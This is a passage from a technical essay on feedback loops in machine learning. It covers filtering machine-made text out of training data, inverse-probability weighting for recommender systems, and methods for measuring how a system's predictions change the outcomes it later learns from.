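Those results were for text from older models. In September 2026, the website builder Wix changed its AI software, and the same method detected none of 67 new Wix sites. It also missed every site that the researchers made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. The commercial Pangram detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages they gave it, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A developer who relies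 on a cheap detector therefore has to keep testing it on the newest models, because error rates measured on older ones may no longer apply.

Machine translations are hard to recognize, even for detectors trained on them. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, two such detectors were right 51% to 71% of the time on single English sentences, averaged over human and machine translations, where guessing would give 50%. On passages of a few sentences, they were right 66% to 86% of the time. General-purpose chatbots did worse. Without examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized at most 30% of the English machine translations. With six examples, they flagged about 45% of the lowest-quality machine translations across all the languages tested, but only about 16% of the best. A filter like that lets through more of the best translations, which have fewer errors to reinforce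 but still enter the training data as if people had written them.

Some clues that a sentence was machine-translated come from outside the sentence. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* recommends counting the languages in which a sentence appears. Sentences found in eight or more languages had clearly worse translations than those found in only two, which suggests that machines translated them in bulk. A page's age is less useful for detecting machine translation than for detecting chatbot text. Pages from before 2022 contain little chatbot text, but machine translation has been free online since 1997.

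Published accounts of training data suggest that developers seldom filter specifically for machine-made text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes filtering 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents by banned words in web addresses, by rules of thumb about the text and by language, which removed more than three quarters of them. *K2-V2* (2025), on another open model, lists steps including checks for quality, duplicates and personal information. Neither list has a step for recognizing machine-made text. The quality filters probably remove some of it, and much of Olmo 3's data predates chatbots, since its crawls run from 2013 to 2024. But machine-made text that passes these filters gets the same treatment as human text. Companies with closed models publish much less about their filters.

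### Where the comparison with policing breaks down

Giving a copied sentence zero weight loses little, because the sentence would not exist without the system and developers could produce it again by running the system. A crime that a patrol discovers, however, would have happened without the patrol. If a police department gave every discovered crime zero weight, it would have almost no data on offences that residents rarely report, such as drug possession. The right weight for a discovered crime depends on the chance of a patrol, which varies by district and by day, while developers only need to know whether the system wrote a sentence to choose its weight.

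Mistakes in weighting and filtering also have different consequences. If a police department thinks the chance of a patrol in a district was 20% when it was really 10%, it gives each discovery there a weight of 5 instead of 10 and halves its estimate of the district's discoverable crime. If a translation filter discards 5% of human translations at random, the developers can still learn how people translate from the rest.

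Real detectors, however, do not make mistakes at random. He and colleagues found that their method flagged a website that hosts the Bible, probably because language models have memorized so much of the Bible that it looks machine-made. A filter that repeatedly discards one kind of human writing creates its own selection effect. Zero weights can also leave gaps. If nearly all Tagalog translations on some subject are machine-made, discarding them leaves developers almost nothing to learn from, and no weight can make up for the missing data, just as none can for a district that officers never enter.

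### Where the right weight is again a matter of degree

Suppose a system produces a twenty-word translation and an editor changes three of the words. The changes show where the editor disagreed with the system. The other seventeen words are weaker evidence, because the editor may have approved of them or just left them alone. An edit-resistant watermark is designed to flag such text, but if developers exclude everything it flags, they lose the editor's corrections, which are the most useful part for fixing the system's errors. If they can reproduce the original translation, they could instead keep the changed words at full weight and discount the rest. The right discount depends on how the editor would have translated the sentence from scratch, which nobody observed. It should probably be large, since *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* cites earlier research in which edited machine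 translations could resemble raw machine output more than unaided human work.

Researchers disagree on whether text that a person wrote and a language model edited counts as AI text. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI text if a language model revised it, while He and colleagues do not want to flag a site whose pages people wrote and a model then polished. Detectors differ too. Of 258 texts that people had written together with language models, the open Pangram detector flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. A developer who discards whatever one of these detectors flags is also choosing how much edited text to keep, perhaps without realizing it.

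People can also learn from a translation system. A student who picks up English partly from machine translations may later write sentences much like the system's. The student chose every word, so there is no copied text to detect, but the sentences might have been different without the system. This resembles an outcome effect, because the system has changed the behaviour it is supposed to imitate. Such sentences may not deserve a discount, though. If a phrase has become normal English, a translation system should learn it, wherever people first saw it. A discount makes more sense if the developers want to know how people would write without the system.

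A third complication is that detectors usually give only a probability of machine origin. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, turned that probability into a graded weight. If $q_i$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that text $i$ is machine-made, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}$$

The exponent $b$ is at least one, and a larger value reduces the weight of suspicious texts more sharply. They used these weights as the probabilities of drawing each text for training. Their detector was about 86% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and text from an unfamiliar model.

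They tested the method on two language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, retraining each for nine rounds on a mixture of Wikipedia text and the model's own output. When they trained on everything, the models got worse. With the weights, the models did not get worse in the experiments where half the pool was human text. Across all the mixtures, the weights lowered the final models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, by 1.5% to 26%. Both models were small and had already been trained on other text, so the result may not carry over to training a large model from scratch.

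The formula resembles the discount in policing, but it only reduces the share of machine-made text in the total weight. When a department weights crimes by the chance of a patrol, the errors in its estimate cancel on average. Suppose a detector accurately gives 100 texts a 90% probability of being machine-made and another 100 texts a 10% probability. Half of the 200 texts are then machine-made. Machine-made text still has 18% of the total weight with $b = 1$, and 11% with $b = 2$. Discarding the first 100 texts would reduce its share to 10%, but it would also remove ten human texts, which may be the only ones of their kind.

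## Setting weights from logged recommendation probabilities

The operator of a recommender, which is software that picks films or songs for its users, can know exactly how likely the system was to show an item, whereas a detector can only estimate the chance that a sentence is machine-made. If the software assigns every film a probability and then draws one at random using those probabilities, the operator can save the chosen film's probability with the viewer's response. This is the most favourable case for inverse-probability weighting, because nobody has to estimate the probabilities afterwards.

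### Why ratings of recommended items mislead

Suppose a service shows a horror film to 900 of its 1,000 horror fans and to 100 of its 1,000 other viewers. The fans give it five stars and everyone else gives it two. If all 2,000 viewers rated it, the average would be 3.5 stars, but the average in the log is 4.7. Every rating is accurate, but the log average is too high because the service showed the film mostly to fans, which is a selection effect.

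A model with a separate estimate for each group would avoid the error. But a recommender has to predict ratings for a huge number of user–item pairs from relatively few records, so it usually describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. In matrix factorization, a common method, the predicted rating is

$$\hat y_{ui} = \theta_u \cdot \beta_i$$

where $\theta_u$ is the list for user $u$ and $\beta_i$ is the list for item $i$. Lists this short can't reproduce every rating, so training has to accept larger errors somewhere. Without weights, it accepts them on pairs that the system seldom shows, because those contribute few records to the total error. The next version then has its worst estimates for items that the last one neglected. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves for a simplified recommender that, without a correction, repeated retraining keeps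 shifting recommendations towards items that already had high exposure, even when the others are relevant.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, start from what the operator would like to minimize, which is the average error over all $U$ users and $I$ items:

$$R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\delta_{ui}$$

Here $\delta_{ui}$ is the error on one pair, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. The operator can calculate it only for pairs with a rating. Let $O_{ui}$ be one for those pairs and zero for the rest, and let $P_{ui}$ be the probability that $O_{ui}$ is one. The weighted version is

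$$\hat R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\frac{O_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

On average $O_{ui}$ equals $P_{ui}$, so the two cancel and $\hat R$ averages to $R$. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with prediction errors in place of harvests. In the horror example, the fans' 900 ratings each get a weight of 1/0.9 and the other 100 ratings each get a weight of 10, so each group counts as 1,000 and the weighted average is 3.5.

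Schnabel and colleagues tested how badly an unweighted average can mislead. They filled in every rating of 1,683 films by 944 users, then hid 95% of them, with high ratings more likely to stay visible. They scored several sets of deliberately flawed predictions. One set predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and another predicted five stars for the same number of four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which wrongly made the first set look better. The weighted estimates, averaged over 50 samples, matched the true values to three decimals.

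Weights also helped on real ratings. Schnabel and colleagues trained a model on Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate and tested it on ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with shoppers rating coats, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. In both cases people had chosen what to rate, so the researchers had to estimate the probability that each rating would be made.

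A recommender's logged probability accounts for whether the system showed a film, but not for whether the viewer then chose to rate it. If half of the people who love a film rate it and only one in twenty of those who dislike it do, weighting by the chance of being shown still leaves people who love it overrepresented by a factor of ten relative to people who dislike it. The logged probabilities are therefore enough only if the service can record the response for everyone who was shown the film, as it can with minutes watched. If the response is a click, the log must also list what each person saw. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that unweighted training implicitly assumes that every user saw every item, although a missing click may only mean that the item never appeared.

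### Adjusting for the previous version of the model

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, worked out the weights for a recommender that its operators retrain again and again. They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Each round has four steps:

1. The system draws its recommendations, $A_t$.
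2. The recommendations and the users' true preferences determine the recorded ratings, $R_t$.
3. Retraining on all the recommendations and ratings so far produces new model parameters, $\hat\Theta_t$, which are the lists of numbers for users and items.
4. These parameters set the probabilities for the next recommendations, $A_{t+1}$.

Ratings from different rounds are therefore not independent samples. For example, suppose one user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If both happen to get a drama first, they rate it highly and the system recommends more dramas. It may then treat their tastes as the same.

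But past ratings can affect the next recommendations only through the parameters. If two services had the same parameters, they would draw from the same probabilities, however different the ratings that produced those parameters. Once the parameters are fixed, all that remains is the random draw, which is unrelated to anyone's taste. Adjusting for the previous model's parameters is therefore enough, and the operator does not need to know users' ages or incomes. In the simplest case, the weight is one divided by the probability that the previous version gave to the recommendation:

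$$w = \frac{1}{P(A_{s,ui}=1 \mid \hat\Theta_{s-1})}$$

where $s$ is the round in which user $u$ got item $i$.

The argument fails if anything else influences both what people see and how they respond. For example, an editor might promote a film to families because families tend to like it. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how routine engineering can cause the same problem. In its simulation, a team adds a second piece of user information to its model for a day and then drops it to save effort. The next model trains on that day's log without the information that had shaped the recommendations, so it misjudges some of them and gets fewer clicks. Clicks recover a day later because each model trains only on the previous day's log. When two versions ran side by side and trained on a shared log, the simpler version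 kept losing clicks throughout the test.

Those models had no weights. Merkov and colleagues note that methods based on the recorded probability of each recommendation avoid the problem, because that probability already reflects all the information behind the choice. The operator has to save the probability when the system makes the recommendation, because recalculating it later from a simplified model would give the wrong weight.

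### Items that cannot be shown twice

Many services never recommend a film that the viewer has already been shown. After the first showing, the probability of recommending it again is zero, so the simple weight no longer works.

Krauth and colleagues get around this by reusing the old rating. In each round, the model's error is known for the user–item pairs already shown, so they use it directly. They estimate the total error on the remaining pairs from the one the system has just drawn, dividing its error by its probability of being drawn. The sum of the two parts is, on average, equal to the total error. A plain average of these estimates over all rounds would favour early records, which are reused more often, so they weight the rounds to give each record the same expected weight regardless of when it arrived.

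Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, had found the same weight for active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people should label. Suppose there are $N$ user–item pairs and the system has made $t$ recommendations, one at a time. If it chose the $s$-th pair with probability $q_s$, that record's weight is

$$w_s = \frac{1}{N-s}\left[(t-s) + \frac{N-t}{(N-s+1)\,q_s}\right]$$

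Krauth and colleagues' weight is $N$ times as large, which makes no difference to training. The first term in the brackets comes from reusing the rating in later rounds. The second is the inverse-probability weight, which matters less as fewer pairs remain unseen.

If the system chose evenly among the remaining pairs, the weight is always one. The table gives the weight for the 50th recommendation from 1,000 pairs when the pair was ten times as likely to be chosen as under an even choice, or a tenth as likely.

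| Recommendations so far | Ten times as likely | A tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 9.5 |
| 900 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

By the end, the system has shown every pair exactly once, so no selection effect is left to correct. In practice, a service shows each user only a tiny part of its catalogue and stays near the top of the table. Implementations should use the probability from the model that made the recommendation. One version of the formula in the paper uses the newest model's probability instead, which does not match the derivation.

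The repair depends on three assumptions. The first is that preferences are stable, so that a person's rating in January is a fair substitute for the one they would give in June. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the model if tastes drift. The second is that there is no interference: recommending an item to one person doesn't change their ratings of other items, or anyone else's ratings, in the same round. Two friends who discuss a film would violate this. The third is that every pair of person and item has some chance of being recommended at some time. If recommendations change what people like, there is also an outcome effect, which these weights do not correct for.

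### Results in simulation

Krauth and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. One was an artificial world that earlier researchers had used to show that recommenders make users' choices more alike. In the other, a model fitted to 100,000 real film ratings generated the users' responses. They ran each experiment ten times and compared three ways of training the same matrix factorization model. The first used the system's own recommendations without correction, the second used them with the new weights, and the third used uniformly sampled pairs. The third has no feedback loop, because its recommendations do not affect its training data.

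The paper measures errors on 100,000 randomly chosen pairs that the system could not recommend during the run. In both environments, training with the weights predicted ratings and ranked items better than uncorrected training did. Uniform sampling did better still in most cases. The paper shows these results only as graphs, but it gives numbers for a third experiment, which repeated an earlier team's setup.

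In that experiment, 3,000 simulated users each received 30 of 1,000 items, and the model trained on the first 20. At each step, a user's 100 top-ranked items were ten times as likely to appear as the others. The test used 20 randomly chosen unseen items per user.

| Training method | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.001 | 1.087 |
| Weights based on item popularity | 1.990 | 1.080 |
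| Poisson factorization, a different model | 1.945 | 1.065 |
| The earlier team's correction | 1.896 | 1.042 |
| Krauth and colleagues' weights | 1.818 | 1.015 |

The new weights reduced the squared error by 9%. But this setup favours weighting, because the probabilities were known and differed by a factor of only ten. A commercial recommender may be thousands of times more likely to recommend its top choices than other items.

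The weights had mixed effects on how similar different users' recommendations were. Krauth and colleagues measured similarity as the number of items recommended to both of two users, divided by the number recommended to either. In the environment based on film ratings, the feedback loop made recommendations more alike and the weights reduced this. In the artificial world, the weights and uniform sampling both made recommendations more alike than uncorrected training did. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the effect on similarity depends on the type of recommender. In its simulated online shop, retraining usually concentrated purchases on fewer items overall, while each customer bought a wider range. An operator therefore can't judge a correction by whether recommendations become more varied.

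### What large weights cost

Weighting removes bias but makes the result depend more on chance. If a few records have very large weights, a single unusual viewer can change the model. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a log has 990 records of weight 1 and 10 records of weight 100. The weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so the effective sample size is $1990^2/100990$, or about 39, even though the log has 1,000 records. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends the statistician Art Owen's rule of rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the number of records. This log would pass at 3.9%, so the rule catches only extreme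 cases. In Krauth and colleagues' third experiment, simple inverse weights would have given an effective sample size of about 58% of the number of records at the start.

The formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the errors they multiply. If records with large weights tend to have small errors, the estimate is more precise than the formula implies.

*Capping* sets a maximum weight. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size in the example rises from 39 to 597, but the ten rare records, which should represent 1,000 cases, represent only 100. Suppose the model's average error is 1 on the common records and 3 on the rare ones. The full weights give an overall average of 2.0, the capped weights give 1.2, and no weights at all give 1.02. This cap makes the estimate much more precise but removes most of the correction. Capping always biases the estimate towards what the system already shows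 most.

A stricter variant discards records whose weight exceeds the limit. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of the advertising system on Microsoft's search engine Bing, reports consistent results from setting the limit at the fifth-largest weight and shows how to bound the resulting bias. The study used past records to predict how a changed system would perform, so each weight was the probability of a choice under the changed system divided by its probability under the old one. These weights should average one. If discarding the large weights lowers the average to 0.97, the discarded records represent about 3% of the changed system's choices. For an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether someone clicks, the bias is then at most about 0.03.

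The operator can use the same calculation to decide how to reduce the uncertainty in an estimate. If most of it comes from the discarded region, the operator needs to make the system's choices more random. If most comes from having too few records, running the same system for longer will help.

*Normalizing* means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases the weights are supposed to represent. If a sample by chance includes too many records with large weights, the divisor also grows, which offsets some of the error. In one of Schnabel and colleagues' tests, normalizing reduced the typical fluctuation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012, but it did not help with their ranking score. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that normalizing helped in some settings with very large weights and made the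 estimates slightly worse in others.

Normalizing the weights biases the estimate. With a single record, the weight cancels, so the estimate equals that record's error, just as it would without a correction. The bias shrinks as records accumulate. Normalizing doesn't change which rating-prediction model comes out best, because the divisor is the same for every candidate.

That is no longer true when training adjusts the recommendation probabilities directly, because the weights are then ratios of new to old probabilities and the divisor depends on the new model. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how a model can then raise its estimated value without supporting data, by moving towards choices that the log hardly covers and so shrinking the divisor.

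A correction can also remove the bias and still leave a worse model. When Farquhar and colleagues weighted actively chosen examples, linear regression improved, but a neural network with about 80,000 parameters got slightly worse at recognizing handwritten digits. They attribute this to two errors that had been partly cancelling out. Fitting the training examples too closely made the network's error look too small, while active learning's preference for hard examples made it look too large. Recommenders usually pick items they predict people will like, so the same cancellation may not occur there. Farquhar and colleagues still advise using the weights to evaluate a finished model, where they found little downside.

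### When the system always shows its top choice

Many recommenders always show the item with the highest score instead of drawing at random. Every record then has a weight of one, as with patrols that always go to the areas at the top of a list, and the correction changes nothing. The effective sample size looks perfect because it equals the number of records. The problem can't be detected from the weights, because the missing records have no weights.

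An operator that has saved the probabilities can check for overlap by adding up the inverse-probability weights from one round. With overlap, the total should be roughly the number of user–item pairs. For a service that has 10,000 films and shows one to each of its 1,000 users, that is about 10 million. If the system always shows its top choice, the total is 1,000.

When only some pairs have zero probability, the weighted estimate leaves out their contribution to the error. Farquhar and colleagues note that this may be acceptable if the contribution is small. But the operator can't tell how small it is without data on those pairs from another source.

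One way to restore overlap is to turn the scores into probabilities, so that items with higher scores appear more often but every item can appear. Another is to show the top choice most of the time and otherwise choose at random from the whole catalogue, with equal probability for each item. Suppose a system with 10,000 films chooses at random for 5% of its recommendations. This restores overlap, but each film outside the top spot has a probability of 0.000005 and a weight of 200,000, while the top choice has a weight of about 1.05. The effective sample size is 5% of the log, because the model learns almost entirely from the random recommendations. Probabilities that fall gradually with the score produce less extreme weights and avoid most of the very poor recommendations.

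Overlap can hold in theory and still be too weak to use. The more items a page combines, the less likely any particular combination becomes. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) examined logged probabilities from display advertising and found that, for banners with four or more slots, the largest weights were very large relative to the number of records. Standard confidence intervals are probably wrong in that case.

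### Tests on live systems

The Bing study tested weighting on real traffic. For each page of search results, the researchers randomly raised or lowered the thresholds that determine which ads appear prominently. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and weighted them to predict what would happen if the thresholds were about 18% lower. They also lowered the thresholds by that amount for a separate share of users' searches, and the actual ad counts, click counts and revenue closely matched the predictions. Randomizing slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is good evidence that recorded probabilities can give accurate estimates without much disruption. However, the test covered only one setting and didn't include repeated retraining or how users and advertisers might react over time.

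YouTube used weights in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) collects the results of live experiments that Chen and colleagues reported in 2019. Each change has its own comparison group, so the effects cannot be added together.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding training data from a 5% share of traffic with random choices | Viewing time +0.07% |
| Basic weights | Videos viewed +0.53%, no significant change in viewing time |
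| Weights adapted to showing several videos at once | Viewing time +0.85%, videos viewed −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | Viewing time −0.52% |

The last row shows that large weights do noticeable harm even with YouTube's amount of data. A looser cap reduces bias, yet the recommendations did worse on viewing time. The probabilities came from a model that estimated the old system's behaviour, so this was not quite the favourable case. Viewing time also doesn't measure bias, since it could go up while the system's estimates for rarely shown videos were still inaccurate.

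Tests like these are uncommon. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found 24 that tested a remedy on live users or over repeated retraining. Five of the 24 used weights, and only two of those, the YouTube study and one on news recommendations, involved live users. The review drew mainly on one database, so it may have missed some studies. It also cites research in which remedies worked at first but failed in the long run, a failure that a single round of testing would not detect.

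Most other studies test on old logs, and the result can depend on the choice of test. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) found that weighting the training data did not improve the standard ranking score. When the researchers also weighted the test records, weighting the training data improved predictions of clicks but not of purchases, which were much rarer. An ordinary test set has the same selection effect as the training data, so a model scores better on it by repeating the old system's choices. A weighted test avoids this, but its accuracy depends on its weights, which here came from how often each item appeared in the data. A test on randomly chosen items, like the one with Yahoo's songs, avoids both problems.

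Recent work mostly deals with less favourable cases, where the probabilities have to be estimated. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) estimates exposure from an item's popularity because its data include no recorded probabilities. It finds that correcting too strongly among popular items reduces accuracy, and proposes gentler weights of adjustable strength. Popularity is a doubtful substitute for exposure, though, since an item may be popular because it is good. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) takes time into account when estimating the probabilities.

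*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) weights whole listening sessions on a music service, where each song can affect how the listener responds to the next. A session's weight is the product of its songs' weights, so a ten-song session gets a weight of 1,024 if the new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each song, and about 0.001 if it is half as likely. The paper therefore limits how many song weights are multiplied, which is another way of accepting some bias for less noise. Multiplying several gave a higher estimated reward, based on likes and listening time, than using only one.

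They tested this only on past data, partly with a model that simulated listeners' responses, and they had to estimate the old system's probabilities. Their estimation method gives every song a probability above zero, even one the old system would never have played. Estimated probabilities can therefore make overlap appear to hold when it does not.

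## Measuring how much a prediction changed the outcome

Weighting by exposure probability corrects for which items a service showed, but not for purchases that happened only because it showed them. To correct for this outcome effect, an operator has to know how many of the recorded purchases would have happened anyway.

Suppose a shop recommends a kettle to 10,000 people and 600 of them buy it. Without the recommendation, 2% of the same people, or 200, would have bought one, so the recommendation caused 400 of the 600 purchases. In general, if $p_1$ is the rate of the outcome with the system's influence and $p_0$ is the baseline rate, the share of recorded events that the system caused is

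$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

and the weight is what remains:

$$w = 1-\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Here the weight is 0.02/0.06, or one third, so the 600 purchases count as 200.

The shop also has to account for the other 400 people. If it only discounts the purchases, the training data contain 200 weighted purchases and 9,400 people who didn't buy, a rate of 2.08% instead of 2%. The error is small because purchases are rare. With a $p_1$ of 60% and a $p_0$ of 20%, the same method gives 33% instead of 20%. The shop can correct this by entering each purchase twice, once as a purchase with weight $p_0/p_1$ and once as a non-purchase with weight $1-p_0/p_1$. The kettle data then contain 200 purchases and 9,800 non-purchases.

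The formula for the caused share assumes that the recommendation never discourages anyone from buying. If it discouraged 50 people who would otherwise have bought the kettle, it must have caused 450 of the 600 purchases, not 400, although the weight still gives the right total.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender with no correction for its own influence. Its positive decisions raised the probability of the outcome by 20%, and its negative decisions lowered it by 20%. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps with retraining, its predictions of users' real interests were about 0.2 too high for one group and about 0.2 too low for the other. Comparing the predictions with recorded outcomes would not have revealed this error, because the model had learned to predict outcomes that included its own effect.

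### The missing baseline rate

The formula is circular because it requires $p_0$, the baseline rate the shop wants the model to learn. The log contains $p_1$ but not $p_0$. If the shop already knew the baseline rate for every kind of customer, it could use those rates and ignore the discounted records. The weight is therefore useful only if the shop can measure $p_0/p_1$ on some cases and apply the ratio to others.

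An average ratio can be badly wrong for particular groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 people are regular customers and half are new, and 300 in each group buy the kettle. Without the recommendation, 180 regulars and 20 new customers would have bought it. The average weight is still one third, and applying it to everyone gives a baseline rate of 2% in both groups. The true rates are 3.6% and 0.4%. The total is right, but the retrained model would predict the same baseline rate for both groups, even though regulars are nine times as likely to buy without the recommendation. The correct weights are 0.6 for regulars and about 0.07 for new customers.

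Even within one group, the ratio applies to another product only if recommendations multiply sales of both by the same factor. Suppose 12% of the people who see a toaster recommended buy it. The toaster's baseline rate is 4% if recommendations triple sales, but 8% if they add four percentage points. The kettle data fit both assumptions, so to tell which is right, the shop would have to measure the effect on several products with different baseline rates.

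The effect can also change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the immediate effect of algorithmic advice from the effects of earlier advice, which can change how people make later decisions. A ratio measured in a two-week pilot may therefore be wrong a year later.

A small pilot can also mislead when one person's prediction affects other people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of car navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on the recommendations other drivers receive. If an app sends 1% of drivers down a side street, they may save ten minutes, but if it sends everyone there, they may all get stuck.

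### Changing predictions at random

The most reliable way to measure the effect is to vary the predictions at random. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) randomly assign each case one of two predictions and compare the outcomes. The assignment doesn't depend on the customer, so any systematic difference between the two groups must come from the predictions. Comparing cases that a working system scored high with those it scored low would not isolate this effect, because a good system gives different scores to people who were already different.

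They also derive how many cases each group needs for a standard test at the 5% significance level:

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(p_0+p_1)-(p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For rates of 2% and 6%, this gives about 185 people per group, which is too few for planning a study. The derivation sets the average test result equal to the significance threshold, so a study of this size would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the shop would need about 377 people per group.

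Estimating the weight takes many more people than detecting an effect. With 377 people per group, about 8 would buy the kettle in the group without the recommendation and 23 in the group with it. The 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from about 0.15 to 0.75. Measuring the weight to within 10% would take more than 25,000 people per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no existing dataset designed to study how predictions change outcomes, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, they found that position affected clicks on men's items, but they found no effect for women's items. The effect on men's items was so small, and clicks were so rare, that the test detected it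 in only 52% of samples of 100,000. They assume that the effect is the same for everyone, so the test can miss the effect of a prediction that encourages some people and discourages as many others.

A hospital or a bank can rarely assign predictions at random. One less drastic option is to vary which of several equally defensible predictions people see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) applies this idea in a field experiment on selective college admissions, where plausible models can give the same applicant different scores. It measures how much a more favourable score changes the admissions decision.

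### Adding a little noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed a gentler form of randomization for software with many interconnected models. Engineers often can't switch off one of these models to see what happens, because other models use its output. The engineers also may not know all the ways its predictions affect its future inputs. The method therefore leaves the model on and adds a small random number to each prediction. If the model's next predictions change with this noise, there is a feedback loop, because the noise has no other way to affect them.

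Let $\nu_t$ be the noise added to today's prediction and $\hat y_{t+1}$ the model's next prediction for the same case. If the effect is linear, so that raising today's prediction by one unit raises the next by $\beta$, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1},\,\nu_t)}{\text{Var}(\nu_t)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how closely the next predictions follow the noise. Suppose the software raises a randomly chosen half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. If the next scores of the first half are 0.06 higher on average than those of the second, then $\hat\beta$ is 0.06/0.2, or 0.3, so 30% of any change in a published score reappears in the next one.

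The precision depends on the size of the noise relative to the natural variation in the predictions. If the next predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise has one of 0.1, 100,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.016. Halving the noise would require four times as many predictions for the same precision. Wager and colleagues reduce the natural variation by first subtracting the value expected given today's prediction. They also extend the method to nonlinear effects, such as a jump when a score crosses the threshold for featuring a search result.

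The researchers tried this in a pilot study on a search engine's classifier, which was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. The pilot used half of about 100,000 historical records to train the model and the other half to simulate feedback over five periods, so it did not measure a real feedback loop. The simulation followed about half a dozen rules, such as increasing a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the prediction was above a threshold. The noise would typically have changed a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback adds to the next prediction. The researchers did, however, specify where the method should look for a jump.

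The method does not solve the circularity, because it can estimate how the next prediction changes when the published one is higher or lower, but not what the next prediction would have been if the model had published nothing. If publishing any score added one point to every later score, the method would not detect it. Wager and colleagues call this missing constant unidentifiable and set the average feedback to zero, which they admit is rather arbitrary. Removing the feedback would require the constant and would introduce errors from the estimate of $\beta$ and from the noise itself, so ignoring weak feedback may do less harm than correcting it.

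### Estimating the effect from past data

Sometimes the only data available come from a system that nobody randomized. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such data can reveal the effect. They want to know the average outcome for people with characteristics $x$ if the system gave them the prediction $\hat y$:

$$M(x,\hat y) = E[\,Y \mid X=x,\ do(\hat Y=\hat y)\,]$$

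$do$ means that someone sets the prediction to $\hat y$, whatever the system would have predicted. $M$ is estimated by training a second model that takes the person's characteristics and the recorded prediction as inputs.

Measuring how much a prediction changed the outcome usually fails if the system always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to applicants with higher predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Let $x$ measure an applicant's debts, let the predicted risk be $\hat y = 2x$, and let the true outcome be $y = x + 0.5\hat y$. Every record then satisfies $y = 2x$. The records fit the true formula, but they fit equally well if the prediction has no effect ($y = 2x$) or if it determines the outcome completely ($y = \hat y$). If the bank switches to a system that predicts $\hat y = x$, the true outcome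 will be $1.5x$, while the two wrong formulas give $2x$ and $x$. More records of the same kind would not help, because no two applicants with the same debts received different predictions, a problem known as lack of overlap.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the effect can be separated from the characteristics:

1. **The predictions contain some randomness.** An organization may already add noise to protect people's privacy, for example. The data then support conclusions about any new system whose predictions the old one had some chance of making.
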